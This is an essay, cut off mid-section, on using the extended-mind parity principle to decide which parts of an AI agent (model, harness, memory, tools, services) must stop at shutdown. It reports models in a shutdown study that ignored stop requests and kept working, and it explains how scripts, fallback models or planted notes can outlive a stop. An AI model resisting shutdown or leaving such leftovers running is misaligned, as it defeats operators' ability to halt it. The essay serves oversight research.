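# The extended-mind parity principle as a test of what belongs to an AI system at shutdown

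## The parts of an AI agent and the question of what must stop

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. Most agents also draw on stored notes, databases, tools and online services, which often run on machines belonging to several firms. Anyone who orders such an agent to shut down therefore has to know which of these things the order covers.

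Philosophers have debated a similar question about people for almost thirty years. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended-mind thesis, which holds that things outside the head can be literal parts of a thinker's mind, not only aids to it. Under its central rule, the parity principle, an outside resource counts as part of the mind because of its function, regardless of its location. An AI agent has no skull to mark its boundary, so a similar rule is an obvious candidate for deciding what belongs to it. Whether the rule can also be used to decide what must stop is a separate and harder question.

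### A travel-booking agent

An agent that books trips might have six parts. The model runs on the developer's servers and serves thousands of other customers at the same time. The harness, which is the ordinary software that sends the model text and carries out the commands it outputs, runs on the user's laptop. The laptop also runs a code tool, which executes short programs, and holds a memory file, a plain text document with notes from earlier trips. The user rents a vector database from a second firm. It stores old itineraries and the travel rules of the user's employer, and it finds passages by similarity of meaning rather than exact wording. The last part is a public search service.

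The user asks for a flight to Lisbon that lands before noon on 14 May and costs less than £200. The harness sends the model this request and the memory file, which includes a note that the user gets ill on small propeller planes. The model outputs a query for the vector database. The harness runs the query and adds the result, a rule against non-refundable fares, to the model's next input. Engineers call this kind of retrieval retrieval-augmented generation. The search service then supplies a list of flights. The model writes a short program that adds baggage fees to each fare, the code tool runs it, and the model outputs an order for the 7.40 flight. The harness sends the order to the airline and adds the booking reference to the memory file. It also sets up a nightly script that checks the fare and rebooks if the price falls by £30.

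Suppose the developer now cuts off the model, and nobody touches anything else.

| Part | Who controls it | After the model stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer | Gives this agent no new output |
| Harness | The user | Keeps running; retries the call, or calls a second model if its settings name one |
| Memory file | The user | Stays as it was, ready for any model that reads it next |
| Vector database | The second firm, with an account for the user | Still answers queries |
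| Code tool | The user | Finishes any program already under way |
| Search service | Its owner | Carries on as before |

The airline still processes the order, and the nightly script still runs. The script only compares two prices, so it needs no model and can keep spending the user's money for weeks. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing agents safely, notes that by the time someone stops an agent, it may have delegated work, scheduled an action or launched a program that runs independently. Stopping the agent can even start new activity. In the paper's example, a task starts when a regular signal from the agent ceases, so an operator has to disable the task before stopping the agent. Similarly, if a harness switches to a backup model whenever the first one fails, stopping the first model can start the backup.

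In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) lists six sites at which someone could halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Halting the agent at any one site does not stop everything. If the model stops answering, the program keeps running and has already issued its tool calls. If the program's server goes down, someone can start the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators need, and it does not undo sent messages or placed orders. Different parties usually control the different sites. In the travel example, switching off the laptop halts the harness and the script but leaves the model, the database and the seat on the 7.40 in place.

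### What builders count as the agent

Engineers have defined the parts of an AI agent, though for other purposes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, which constructs the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists more parts. Around the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes), it places memory stores, skills (reusable written procedures) and protocols (fixed formats for dealing with tools and other agents). The harness hosts all three. Here, "composite AI system" means a model together with its harness, memory stores, tools and outside services.

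Neither account settles whether a rented database is part of the agent. Zhou and colleagues treat the line between agent and environment as a design choice, to be judged by how well the resulting system performs. They have good reason to look beyond the model, since many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing what surrounds it while leaving its weights the same. This approach suits a builder but is less useful to someone carrying out a stop order, who needs a line that does not depend on the builder's design preferences.

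### The shutdown problem

Research on shutdown has mostly dealt with a different question, whether an agent would cooperate. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how the problem has narrowed. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked for agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them later. In 2024 Elliott Thornley asked only for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition, an agent that never did anything would pass. Thorstad replaces the button with a request of any kind and makes the requirement relative to particular circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing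 a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one.

All these versions have "the agent" as their subject, but none specifies what the agent includes. Shutdown tests can have the same gap. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The researchers counted a response as a stop if the model returned a command to terminate. On the first two sets, they did not execute any of the task commands, so there were no leftover processes to find. This is a reasonable way to measure how a model responds to a request, but the travel agent could pass such a test while its nightly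 script kept rebooking flights.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that whether an agent resists being turned off depends partly on whether the thing being turned off is the thing with the goals. Ending a conversation shuts down the thing with the goals if each conversation has its own, but not if all running copies of a model share one set, because the other copies carry on. They apply the point to Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its models, which the company made partly because of behaviour aimed at avoiding shutdown. If the goals belong to a conversation or a swarm of agents, preserving the weights will not have the intended effect.

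Their own proposal sorts AI systems by shared goals. This suits legal liability, their main subject, because a penalty deters only something whose goals it can frustrate. It is not much help with a vector database, which has no goals, no matter how strongly its contents shape what the model does. A rule based on function may work better for the database.

### From functionalism to parity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in a cognitive system, not its internal constitution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice, whatever its materials. Similarly, if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything with that function in a suitable system is a memory.

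Under the parity principle, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. The argument starts from the premise that a store in someone's brain counts as memory because of what it does, which can be described without mentioning location. If the store were moved outside the skull and kept the same role, nothing that made it memory would have changed, so it would still be memory.

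Clark and Chalmers argue from cases, beginning with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in the imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape fits, so pressing it is part of their thinking. If a neural implant performed the rotation as fast as the computer does, most people would call the implant's work cognitive. The computation has the same structure in both cases, and the only remaining difference is whether it happens inside the skull. Treating that difference as decisive would assume the very thing in dispute. Cognition can't be limited to conscious processes either, because much ordinary cognition, such as retrieving a memory, happens outside awareness.

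One can resist the derivation by asking how finely to describe the role. The travel agent's database qualifies if the role is simply "stores information for later use". A description that included the characteristic ways human memory fades and distorts would exclude the database, and might exclude much of a language model as well. The derivation also depends heavily on the phrase "in a suitable system", since a notebook forgotten in a drawer stores information too. To rule out such cases, Clark and Chalmers add conditions in their story of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook.

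Applying the parity principle requires first choosing a core, the component taken as the thinker, and this choice is easier to overlook with humans than with AI systems. The principle compares what is outside the core with what would count if it were inside. For humans, the usual core is the brain, perhaps with the rest of the body. For the travel agent, the core might be the model alone, in which case "in the head" could mean in the trained weights or in the text of the current input. If the core also includes the harness, the memory file on the same laptop starts out much closer to the inside. The principle doesn't specify how to choose among these options.

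### Three questions that come apart

The parity principle is a test only of what belongs to a system's cognition. What belongs to the agent and what has to stop at shutdown are separate questions, though all three are easily confused.

Even for people, philosophers disagree about whether something that is part of an agent's cognition is also part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto himself is best regarded as a system made up of organism and notebook. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, separates the extended mind thesis from the extended self thesis and argues against the second. On such a view, a database could be part of an agent's thinking without being part of the agent.

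Inferring what must stop from what belongs to the agent is also unreliable. The travel agent's nightly script compares two fares, which might well count as thinking if someone did it in their head. But once the script is in place it exchanges nothing with the model, and Clark and Chalmers require a two-way interaction. The script is therefore probably outside the agent's cognition, yet it plainly has to stop. The vector database is arguably part of the cognition if every booking depends on it, but it does nothing without queries, so the user can leave it running once the harness has lost its access. The memory file is just as inert, but *Safe AI Evaluation* includes saved instructions that could restart the work among the things to disable, and a line in the file such as "rebook whenever the fare drops" would be one.

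To get a shutdown rule from parity, one must therefore also assume that whatever belongs to an agent's cognition belongs to the agent, and that whatever belongs to the agent must stop. Neither assumption is part of the extended-mind thesis. No published work appears to use the thesis or its conditions to define shutdown. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) and *The Library Theorem* (2026) both apply parity to the external memory of AI agents, but they are about how such memory improves reasoning. Zhou and colleagues take an engineering lesson from Clark and Chalmers and explicitly decline to adopt the stronger claims about what a mind is. Applying the conditions to shutdown is this report's own inference, and it may be a bad one.

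### What a usable boundary needs

A shutdown boundary separates what must stop from what may continue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI control might fail, argues that an off switch is most useful as part of a wider plan that identifies what to stop, who can authorise the shutdown, how the other components will respond and which functions must continue by other means. Four requirements on the boundary itself therefore seem reasonable.

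A test of what belongs to an AI system at shutdown has to give a yes or a no for each component, because an engineer deciding which processes to stop cannot act on the finding that a database is mostly part of the agent. Existing law is often vague on this point. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a "safe state" but, as Perez observes, does not define one.

Someone other than the agent must also be able to check the answer from logs, network traffic or a list of running programs. The agent's own report is weak evidence. In runs where the models could not verify who had sent the request, Biyani and colleagues counted 502 failures to comply, and in 385 of them the model neither stopped nor registered a refusal. Most of the time it continued with the task. The records also need protection, since an agent that can edit its own logs can defeat the check. Any condition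 that depends on whether a model "trusts" what it retrieves will be hard to check this way, unless some observable sign can stand in for the trust.

The boundary must also stay fixed while the agent is being stopped. Perez notes that a program which loses one tool may retry, substitute another or send the task by a different route. Suppose a resource belongs to the agent whenever the agent relies on it. If the user cuts off the vector database and the harness falls back on the search service for the same information, the search service becomes part of the agent and must be stopped too. This can happen again with each new substitute. Fixing the list of components before the stop begins would avoid this, but might miss whatever the agent turns to next.

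Finally, the boundary can include only what the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, may lawfully switch off. A stop that reaches too far can cut off people it was not aimed at. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company, which could not sort its users by nationality, withdrew both models from everyone. The travel agent's user has authority only to end the harness, delete the script, revoke the agent's access to the model and the database, and ask the airline to cancel the booking. If a rule placed the public search service inside the agent, the user could not lawfully comply.

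## Otto's notebook and the conditions for counting as memory

The travel agent's memory file has a close counterpart in Otto's notebook, the example from which Clark and Chalmers drew their conditions.

### Otto and Inga

Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Most people would agree that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she tried to remember it. Philosophers call such a belief standing or dispositional, because it is stored in memory and available for use. An occurrent belief is one she is consciously thinking about at the time.

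Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was on 53rd Street, because the entry in his notebook plays the same role for him as a stored memory does for her.

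The philosopher Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook cause and explain his behaviour and conscious thoughts in the same way as standing beliefs in his brain.
2. Standing beliefs in his brain are mental states.
3. Anything that plays the same role as one of a person's mental states is itself a mental state of that person.
4. The entries are therefore mental states of Otto's.
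5. Whatever contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. The notebook is therefore part of Otto's mind, which extends into the world.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Clark and Chalmers put most of their effort into defending one of them, that the notebook entry and the brain memory play the same role. The obvious alternative is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum after reading it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and says it is still the most common response. But nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory held the address, consulted it and then formed a belief about the museum. The extra step is pointless in her case, and also in Otto's if he uses his notebook as habitually as she uses her memory.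 If he opened it only once a month, the two-step account would be the better one.

Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards, who wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake and walks there instead. Since the two men's brains match, the difference in what they believe must lie in the notebooks. Gertler replies that a notebook affects behaviour only through what its owner consciously believes after reading it. If Twin Otto misread his handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street, as Otto does. This is true, but it seems equally true of Inga, whose stored memory gets her to the museum only once she recalls it. Gertler accepts this consequence and gives up the premise about standing beliefs, holding that only occurrent states are mental in the full sense.

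### The four conditions

Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case that make the word "belief" clearly apply to it.

The reliability condition is that the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, so he rarely acts without consulting it when an entry would be relevant. This answers the worry that people can lose outside resources too easily. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't use the notebook in the dark or in the shower, but Inga also loses access to her beliefs when she sleeps, and she still has them. Short gaps are harmless as long as the information is there when it is needed. A guidebook that Otto opened once would not qualify, and a personal organiser would be doubtful if its owner often answered "I don't know" without looking in it.

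The accessibility condition requires the information to be directly available without difficulty. Inga's memory probably has a much faster link to the rest of her brain than Otto has to his notebook, but Clark and Chalmers argue that this difference is not important. They give the example of Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain. Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, provided she can get at the information. They would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle for it or needed a psychotherapist's help.

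Otto also meets the endorsement condition, because he automatically accepts what he reads. Clark later contrasted this with how we treat other people's opinions, which we usually examine before accepting. An entry should get about as much trust as a clear memory. In the comments on Kenneth Aizawa's blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Chalmers said that to endorse something is, more or less, to believe it occurrently, or consciously. Aizawa had worried that equating endorsement with belief would make the condition trivial, since a stored entry would be a belief if its owner believed it on reading it. Chalmers saw no problem in using conscious belief to help explain stored belief.

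Finally, Otto consciously endorsed each entry in the past, and the entry is there because he did. Clark and Chalmers are unsure about this condition, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously accepting them. The condition also makes belief depend partly on history. In a footnote, they suggest that one could remove the historical element, or keep it as long as belief depends mainly on present features. Clark omits past endorsement from his later list.

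In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, the philosopher Robert Rupert (2004) points out a problem with dropping the requirement of past endorsement. Almost anyone with a telephone can reach directory enquiries easily and reliably, and will accept whatever number the operator gives. By the other three conditions, that person already has a correct belief about every listed number. Requiring past endorsement avoids this absurd result, but conscious endorsement happens inside the head. The requirement therefore gives the inner mind a special status and makes the notebook look like a tool that the mind uses. Rupert also considers requiring only that the person caused the records to exist, but he finds this too weak because one keystroke can create an enormous database. The same objection applies to software agents, which can write thousands of lines to disk that no model or person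 ever reviews.

### Applying the conditions to the travel agent

Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions for people, so applying them to the travel agent's memory file takes some interpretation. If the core is the model alone, the file is outside it, as the notebook is outside Otto.

| Condition | Relevant configuration | Relevant logs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the harness sends the file with every request | How often the model had the file before it ordered | Met |
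| Accessibility | Permissions, passwords and limits on input length | Failed or shortened reads | Met |
| Endorsement | Any instruction to confirm notes with the user | Orders that follow a note without a check | Probably met |
| Past endorsement | Which programs and people can edit the file | Who or what wrote each line | Met for some lines only |

The travel agent's harness sends the whole file with every request, so the model never acts without it. Someone could establish this from the harness's settings and confirm it with a sample of logged requests. In another common design, the model has to output a command to read the file, so the settings establish only that it can. Someone would then have to pick out the bookings for which a note was relevant and count how often the model read the file before ordering. If it did so in 190 cases out of 200, it rarely acts without consulting the file.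 If it did so in only 120, the condition probably isn't met, but Clark and Chalmers give no threshold.

Access is easier to establish, since the file has no password. A log with few failed reads would be good evidence, though an engineer should also check whether the harness shortens long files to fit the model's input limit. If the harness always cuts off the last page, the model cannot access the notes on that page.

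Logs can record behaviour that resembles trust, but not trust itself. If the model removes every propeller flight from the list without asking the user or searching further, it has treated the note about propeller planes as true. If it first asks whether the note still holds, it is doubtful that the model endorses it. Twin Otto suggests a more direct test that is practical with software. An engineer could run two copies of the agent with the same weights, settings and request, delete the propeller note from one copy, and compare the bookings over many runs. A consistent difference would show that the model's choices depend on the note, but not quite that the model endorses it, since a model might act on a note while giving signs of doubting it. Experiments are needed to find out whether models believe what they retrieve.

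On a strict reading, the requirement of past endorsement would count only some lines of the file as part of the agent's memory. Suppose the model wrote the propeller note after the user complained about a flight. The log would contain the model's output followed by the new line, which is about as close to past endorsement as a log can get, since no log can establish that anything was conscious. But the harness copied the booking reference from the airline's reply, so the model never endorsed it. The user may have typed other lines. And if the developer has since released a new version of the model, an earlier version wrote even the propeller note.

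### How closely must a notebook resemble a brain?

Even a file that met every condition might not be memory in the psychologist's sense. Rupert argues that human memory has specific features that notebooks lack. In one type of experiment, people learn pairs of names, such as husbands and wives. The experimenters then say that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and ask people to learn the new pairs. People learn these more slowly than the original list, because "John" still reminds them of "Sally" when the answer is now "Mary". Psychologists call this negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists on a notepad can read the right answer off the new list at the first attempt.

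Rupert's other main example is the generation effect. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower asked some people to read sentences that linked two words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and asked others to make up their own. Those who made up sentences remembered the pairs better. There is no reason to expect a difference if everyone can look up the pairs in a notebook during the test.

Effects like these are central to the scientific study of memory, so Rupert concludes that brain memory and notebooks belong to different scientific kinds. He doubts that defining "memory" broadly enough to cover both, as any kind of access to information, would explain much. Under that definition, a man who lives in a library remembers everything in its books, but explaining which questions he gets right would still require knowing whether he recalled the answers or looked them up. Rupert prefers the hypothesis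 of embedded cognition, which holds that thinking depends heavily on outside props but does not include them as parts. He thinks it explains the same findings and departs less from existing theory.

Clark accepts that the differences exist but denies that they decide the matter. He claims only that the stored address is ready to guide Otto's behaviour much as Inga's memory guides hers. Replying to a similar objection from Fred Adams and Aizawa, he also suggests that processes inside the brain may differ just as much. Conscious seeing and the unconscious use of vision to guide movement seem to involve very different computations, yet both belong to the mind. He compares the study of the mind to the study of home audio systems, which is a coherent subject even though it covers many kinds of components and forces.

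I would expect Clark's coarse description to be more useful for shutdown than for psychology. -

A psychologist who ignored negative transfer would make wrong predictions about learning. Someone stopping the travel agent mainly needs to know whether a stored fact can still affect a booking, and learning curves hardly matter for that. But Rupert's objection has a version that does not depend on human memory. A model's parametric memory is the information it can use without looking anything up, and it is stored in the trained weights. Training a network on new material often damages what it learned before, whereas adding a line to a text file leaves the other lines intact. If parametric memory is the standard, the memory file fails for much the same reason as the notepad.

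*In Search of Clarity about Parity* (Wheeler 2011) argues that the parity principle never took the human brain as its standard. We can imagine an outside process in the head, with its function unchanged, without comparing it to the details of what brains already do. Wheeler quotes Clark's description of the aim as "equality of opportunity", meaning that nobody should dismiss a process because of its location.

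Some standard is still necessary, and Wheeler thinks it should come from science. Researchers would first work out what makes something part of a cognitive system, without mentioning location, and then look for where such things occur. A device that could not store information and retrieve it to suit the context would not count as memory wherever it was located, but a device that lacked negative transfer might still count. Clark prefers to rely on people's rough sense of what is cognitive, because he suspects that the mechanisms of the mind are too varied for one theory. Wheeler answers that the known mechanisms still have family resemblances, and that ordinary intuition already tends to place the mind inside the skin.

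This defence answers Rupert's objection, but it makes parity depend on a theory that Wheeler does not supply there. Rupert agrees that parity depends on such a theory, and concludes in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2012) that the parity principle cannot by itself separate cognition from everything else. The lack of a theory is a bigger problem for AI, since few people have settled intuitions about which operations of a harness would count as thinking.

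### Martians and unread books

Loosening the standard creates a different difficulty, which the philosopher Mark Sprevak developed into a dilemma. Functionalism appeals to many philosophers because it allows for minds built very differently from ours. Clark, for example, imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and interpret them later, and he thinks we would readily accept this as part of their minds. To include such Martians, a description of memory has to be coarse enough that it doesn't require negative transfer or the generation effect.

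A Martian might be born with a whole library of these images, most of which it has never examined. If it is enough that the information is stored and available, the unexamined images are part of the Martian's mind. By parity, the unread books on a person's shelf are part of that person's mind, since they would count if they were in the head. A finer description could exclude the books, but it might also exclude the Martian and Otto's notebook. Sprevak concludes that no stable position admits the notebook and little else. An AI agent's equivalent of the unread books might be 10,000 company documents that someone copied to the laptop and the model has never opened.

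The four conditions seem to exclude an unread book, because its owner doesn't consult it before acting and has never endorsed what is in it. But a fair test has to apply to the brain as well, and ordinary memories often fail these conditions. Aizawa imagines Dotto, who always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts the names that come to mind. Dotto appears to have normal memories that he does not endorse. Someone with the word "koala" on the tip of their tongue still has the memory, though they can't easily retrieve it. Rupert adds that people often act without recalling relevant things they know. Applying the conditions only to outside resources would make location matter, which parity was supposed to prevent.

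Some functionalists think they can avoid the dilemma. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, a chapter replying to Sprevak, distinguishes what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a human belief. It allows that human belief may require links to consciousness or deliberate judgement, while Martians have a different set of connected states. This preserves functionalism and keeps unread books out of the mind, but it may also exclude Otto's notebook. In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Wadham argues that Clark's case rests on an optional and undefended assumption about mental kinds, and also criticises Sprevak's attempt to reduce that case to absurdity.

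### The opposite principle

*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* argues against the parity principle by reversing it. Under the reversed principle, a process in the head that would not count as cognitive outside the head does not count as cognitive inside it either. Most people would not, at first glance, regard an address on a piece of paper as a mental state. By the reversed principle, Inga's stored address is not a mental state either, and she and Otto have the address in mind only while they are consciously thinking of it. Gertler reached a similar view by rejecting standing beliefs.

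Both principles treat the boundary of the skull as irrelevant, but they give opposite results in the same case. The paper argues that one can choose between them only by already having a view on whether minds extend, so the parity principle cannot be used to argue that minds extend. A defender of the parity principle might reply that it is very odd to deny that Inga believes anything about the museum until she thinks of it. The paper answers that extended minds also conflict with common sense, so this objection doesn't favor either principle.

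This seems right as an objection to relying on intuition, but it has less force against Wheeler's proposal. If a theory settled what counts as cognitive without reference to location, a given function would count in both places or in neither, and the two principles would agree. Without such a theory, the choice between them matters a great deal for the travel agent. An engineer might start from the judgement that a text file on a disk is not thinking. By the rival principle, unused facts in the model's weights would not be part of its cognition either. Only the computation in progress would count, so a stop order based on this principle would cover nothing in storage.

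Gertler also gives the example of Elsa, whose thoughts are controlled by a demon. The demon's influence is constant and immediate, Elsa can't help accepting the beliefs it gives her, and she once willingly gave it control, mistaking it for a virtuous creature. Gertler argues that the demon therefore meets all four conditions, although Elsa would surely regard it as something outside her. One could dispute whether handing over control in general amounts to endorsing each belief, but none of the other three conditions concerns who is in control. An attacker's server that constantly rewrote the travel agent's notes might meet them too.

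### Using a rule of thumb to stop an agent

Many of these counterexamples lose their force if the conditions were never meant as a definition. Clark calls the parity principle a "rule of thumb" and the conditions "rough-and-ready". In the discussion under Aizawa's post, Aizawa asked Chalmers whether a stored item had to meet at least one, two, three or all four of the conditions. Chalmers rejected every version. He said the closest was that meeting all four is enough, but he called even that "more of an indicator" than a sufficient condition. He compared the conditions to the features that make Monopoly a game, because something quite different can lack those features and be a game for other reasons. The 1998 paper likewise allows that borderline cases may have no definite answer, or an answer that varies with context.

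That is a reasonable way to treat an everyday word like "belief", but it causes trouble for a shutdown boundary. The booking reference that the harness wrote into the memory file probably meets three of the four conditions but not past endorsement. Given the same logs, a rule requiring three conditions would include it, and a rule requiring all four would exclude it. An operator could set a rule in advance and let others check the result. For example, a store might belong to the agent if it meets three conditions and the model reads it before at least 90% of relevant orders. But the extended-mind thesis gives no reason to prefer 90% to 70%, and a company that wanted a short list of things to stop could choose the higher figure.

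Failing a condition is also poor evidence that something can safely keep running. The nightly script is not a store that the model consults, but it still has to stop. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has slipped into his notebook. If an outsider had slipped an instruction to rebook into the memory file, the operator would have to find and disable it whether or not the model counted as believing it. The conditions can help the operator find leftover instructions, since a file that the model reads before every booking is an obvious place to look. Whether to delete, lock or keep the file then depends on what its contents could cause.

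## A calculator or code interpreter that the model calls

Unlike a notebook, which stores answers that someone has already found, a calculator works them out on request. Many AI agents have a more flexible kind of calculator called a code interpreter, which runs programs written in a language such as Python. Trott points out in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* that many commercial chatbots are language models with access to outside applications such as a Python shell or a search engine. The travel agent's code tool is a code interpreter.

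### Multiplying 777 by 999

Suppose the user asks the travel agent for 777 × 999.

| Step | Where it runs | Who owns the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The harness sends the model the question and a description of the code tool | Laptop | The user |
| The model outputs a request to run `print(777 * 999)` | Data centre | The developer or its cloud supplier |
| The harness recognises the request and starts the interpreter | Laptop | The user |
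| The interpreter prints 776223 and exits | Laptop | The user |
| The harness adds the number to the earlier text and calls the model again | Laptop | The user |
| The model outputs a sentence that gives the answer as 776,223 | Data centre | The developer or its cloud supplier |

The model does nothing for this user while the interpreter runs. Its first output ends with the request to run the interpreter, and the second call to the model may go to a different machine in the data centre. Some developers run the interpreter on their own servers rather than the model provider's, in a sealed-off environment called a sandbox. The multiplication has the same function in either case, so the parity principle should treat the two cases alike, even though a different party has the right to switch the interpreter off.

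A model may not need the interpreter for this calculation. Language models used to be poor at arithmetic. In 2020, Floridi and Chiriatti reported that GPT-3 could solve x + 4 = 10 but answered 50000 when they asked it to solve x + 40000 = 100000. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, could not reproduce the mistake with a later version of ChatGPT. They use 777 × 999 as an example of a calculation that a person might do either mentally or with pen and paper. They argue that if using pen and paper is extended thinking, it is still extended thinking when the person could have done the calculation mentally. The same should hold for a model that uses the interpreter but could have multiplied the numbers without it. It would not hold if the model ignored the printed result and relied on its own, because the interpreter would then have contributed nothing to the answer.

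### Extended processing without extended belief

Akagi (2009) distinguishes two claims that Clark and Chalmers made: extended cognition, the claim that some of the processing behind thought takes place outside the head, and extended mentality, the claim that mental states such as beliefs are partly outside it. The multiplication bears only on extended cognition. The Tetris example also supports extended cognition, while Otto's notebook supports extended mentality. Clark and Chalmers acknowledged that the Tetris argument leaves open whether the brain alone determines a person's beliefs and desires.

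Like the Tetris button, the interpreter performs one step in solving a problem, and the model uses the result. But it is hard to find a belief in the interpreter, because the number 776,223 was not stored anywhere in it before the call. If being able to produce an answer counted as believing it, an agent with an interpreter would already believe the product of every pair of numbers the laptop could multiply. Sprevak argued that the parity principle has such consequences, for example that anyone with a graphing calculator knows integral calculus. Akagi replies that Sprevak confuses the two claims.

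According to Akagi, processing and belief have different kinds of functional role. An item's computational role is its place in a series of operations on representations. Its rational role depends on how its meaning bears on other states, so that a belief can be justified or can conflict with another belief. A pocket calculator's states have only computational roles. The calculator may display 42 because of a fault, but it can't be unreasonable, and the same is true of the interpreter when it malfunctions. If the model has beliefs, it could believe that the product is 776,223 once the number is in its input.

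Wheeler, in *Breaking the Waves*, doubts that anyone can draw a general line between cognition and mind without being arbitrary, and notes that Clark mostly dropped the distinction in later work. The distinction is still useful here because it explains why the notebook conditions, which Clark and Chalmers drew from a case of stored belief, fit an interpreter so badly. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, make a similar complaint about pencils. The accessibility condition concerns information in the resource, but a mathematician doing a sum isn't really getting information out of the pencil. The requirement of past endorsement fits no better, since there was no stored answer to endorse. Only the condition of automatic endorsement applies easily, because a model that repeats the printed number without checking it has accepted it much as Otto accepts an entry.

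The reliability condition can be applied, but it has the odd result that a change meant to save computing costs could move the boundary of an agent's mind. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) describes tool overuse, in which agents call tools for tasks they could solve from parametric knowledge. An agent that sent every sum to the interpreter would meet the condition for arithmetic. If its developer trained it to call the interpreter only for hard sums, it might no longer meet the condition.

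The Tetris example doesn't fully support even the claim about processing. Clark and Chalmers assumed that a neural implant that rotated shapes would count as cognitive. Akagi points out that the implant's location can't be the reason, since a stone in someone's head would not be cognitive. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* also argues that the example is harder to set up than Clark and Chalmers thought. By Akagi's reasoning, building a multiplication circuit into the model would not automatically make the circuit's work cognitive.

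### The coupling–constitution objection

Adams and Aizawa open their paper with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a cognitive process (constitution) because it interacts closely and causally with one (coupling). Nerve cells, for example, interact closely with the muscles they control but are not parts of those muscles.

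Adams and Aizawa give two further examples in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but the expansion does not spread into the room. A bowling ball and the surface of the alley together knock down the pins, but the ball's spinning does not extend into the alley. Adams and Aizawa accept that a brain and its tools, like the ball and the alley, can be described as a single causal process. They deny only that this makes the whole process cognitive. On their view, the exchange between the model and the interpreter would at most show that both contributed to the answer.

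They accept the parity principle, which they take to mean only that whether a process is cognitive does not depend on whether it happens inside the head. They also allow that minds could extend to include manufactured parts, for example if surgeons replaced the light-sensitive cells of someone's eye with synthetic ones that worked identically. But they think ordinary tools are too different from brains to become part of a mind in this way.

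Adams and Aizawa call what makes a process cognitive the "mark of the cognitive", and they admit that psychology has no established theory of it. Their own proposal has two parts, and the better-known one is that cognition involves non-derived content, which is content that does not depend on other existing content. A stop sign has derived content, because people agreed on what it would mean. Nobody can give a group of neurons meaning by agreement, since nobody can pick out the right neurons to assign the meaning to. A thought about a tree must therefore get its content in some other way, perhaps from causal links between brain states and trees. Adams and Aizawa leave open how much of each cognitive state must have non-derived content, but they hold that a process with none is not cognitive.

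The other part of Adams and Aizawa's proposal concerns how the processing works. Brains seem to process information by principles that DVD players, radios and cameras do not share, and those devices also differ greatly from one another. Adams and Aizawa therefore doubt that a single science could cover both brains and tools.

By this standard, the interpreter's multiplication isn't cognitive. The numeral 776223 means a particular number because of a convention about digits, and the asterisk in the code means multiplication because Python's designers chose it to. The interpreter also doesn't multiply the way a brain does.

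### Does the model itself have the mark?

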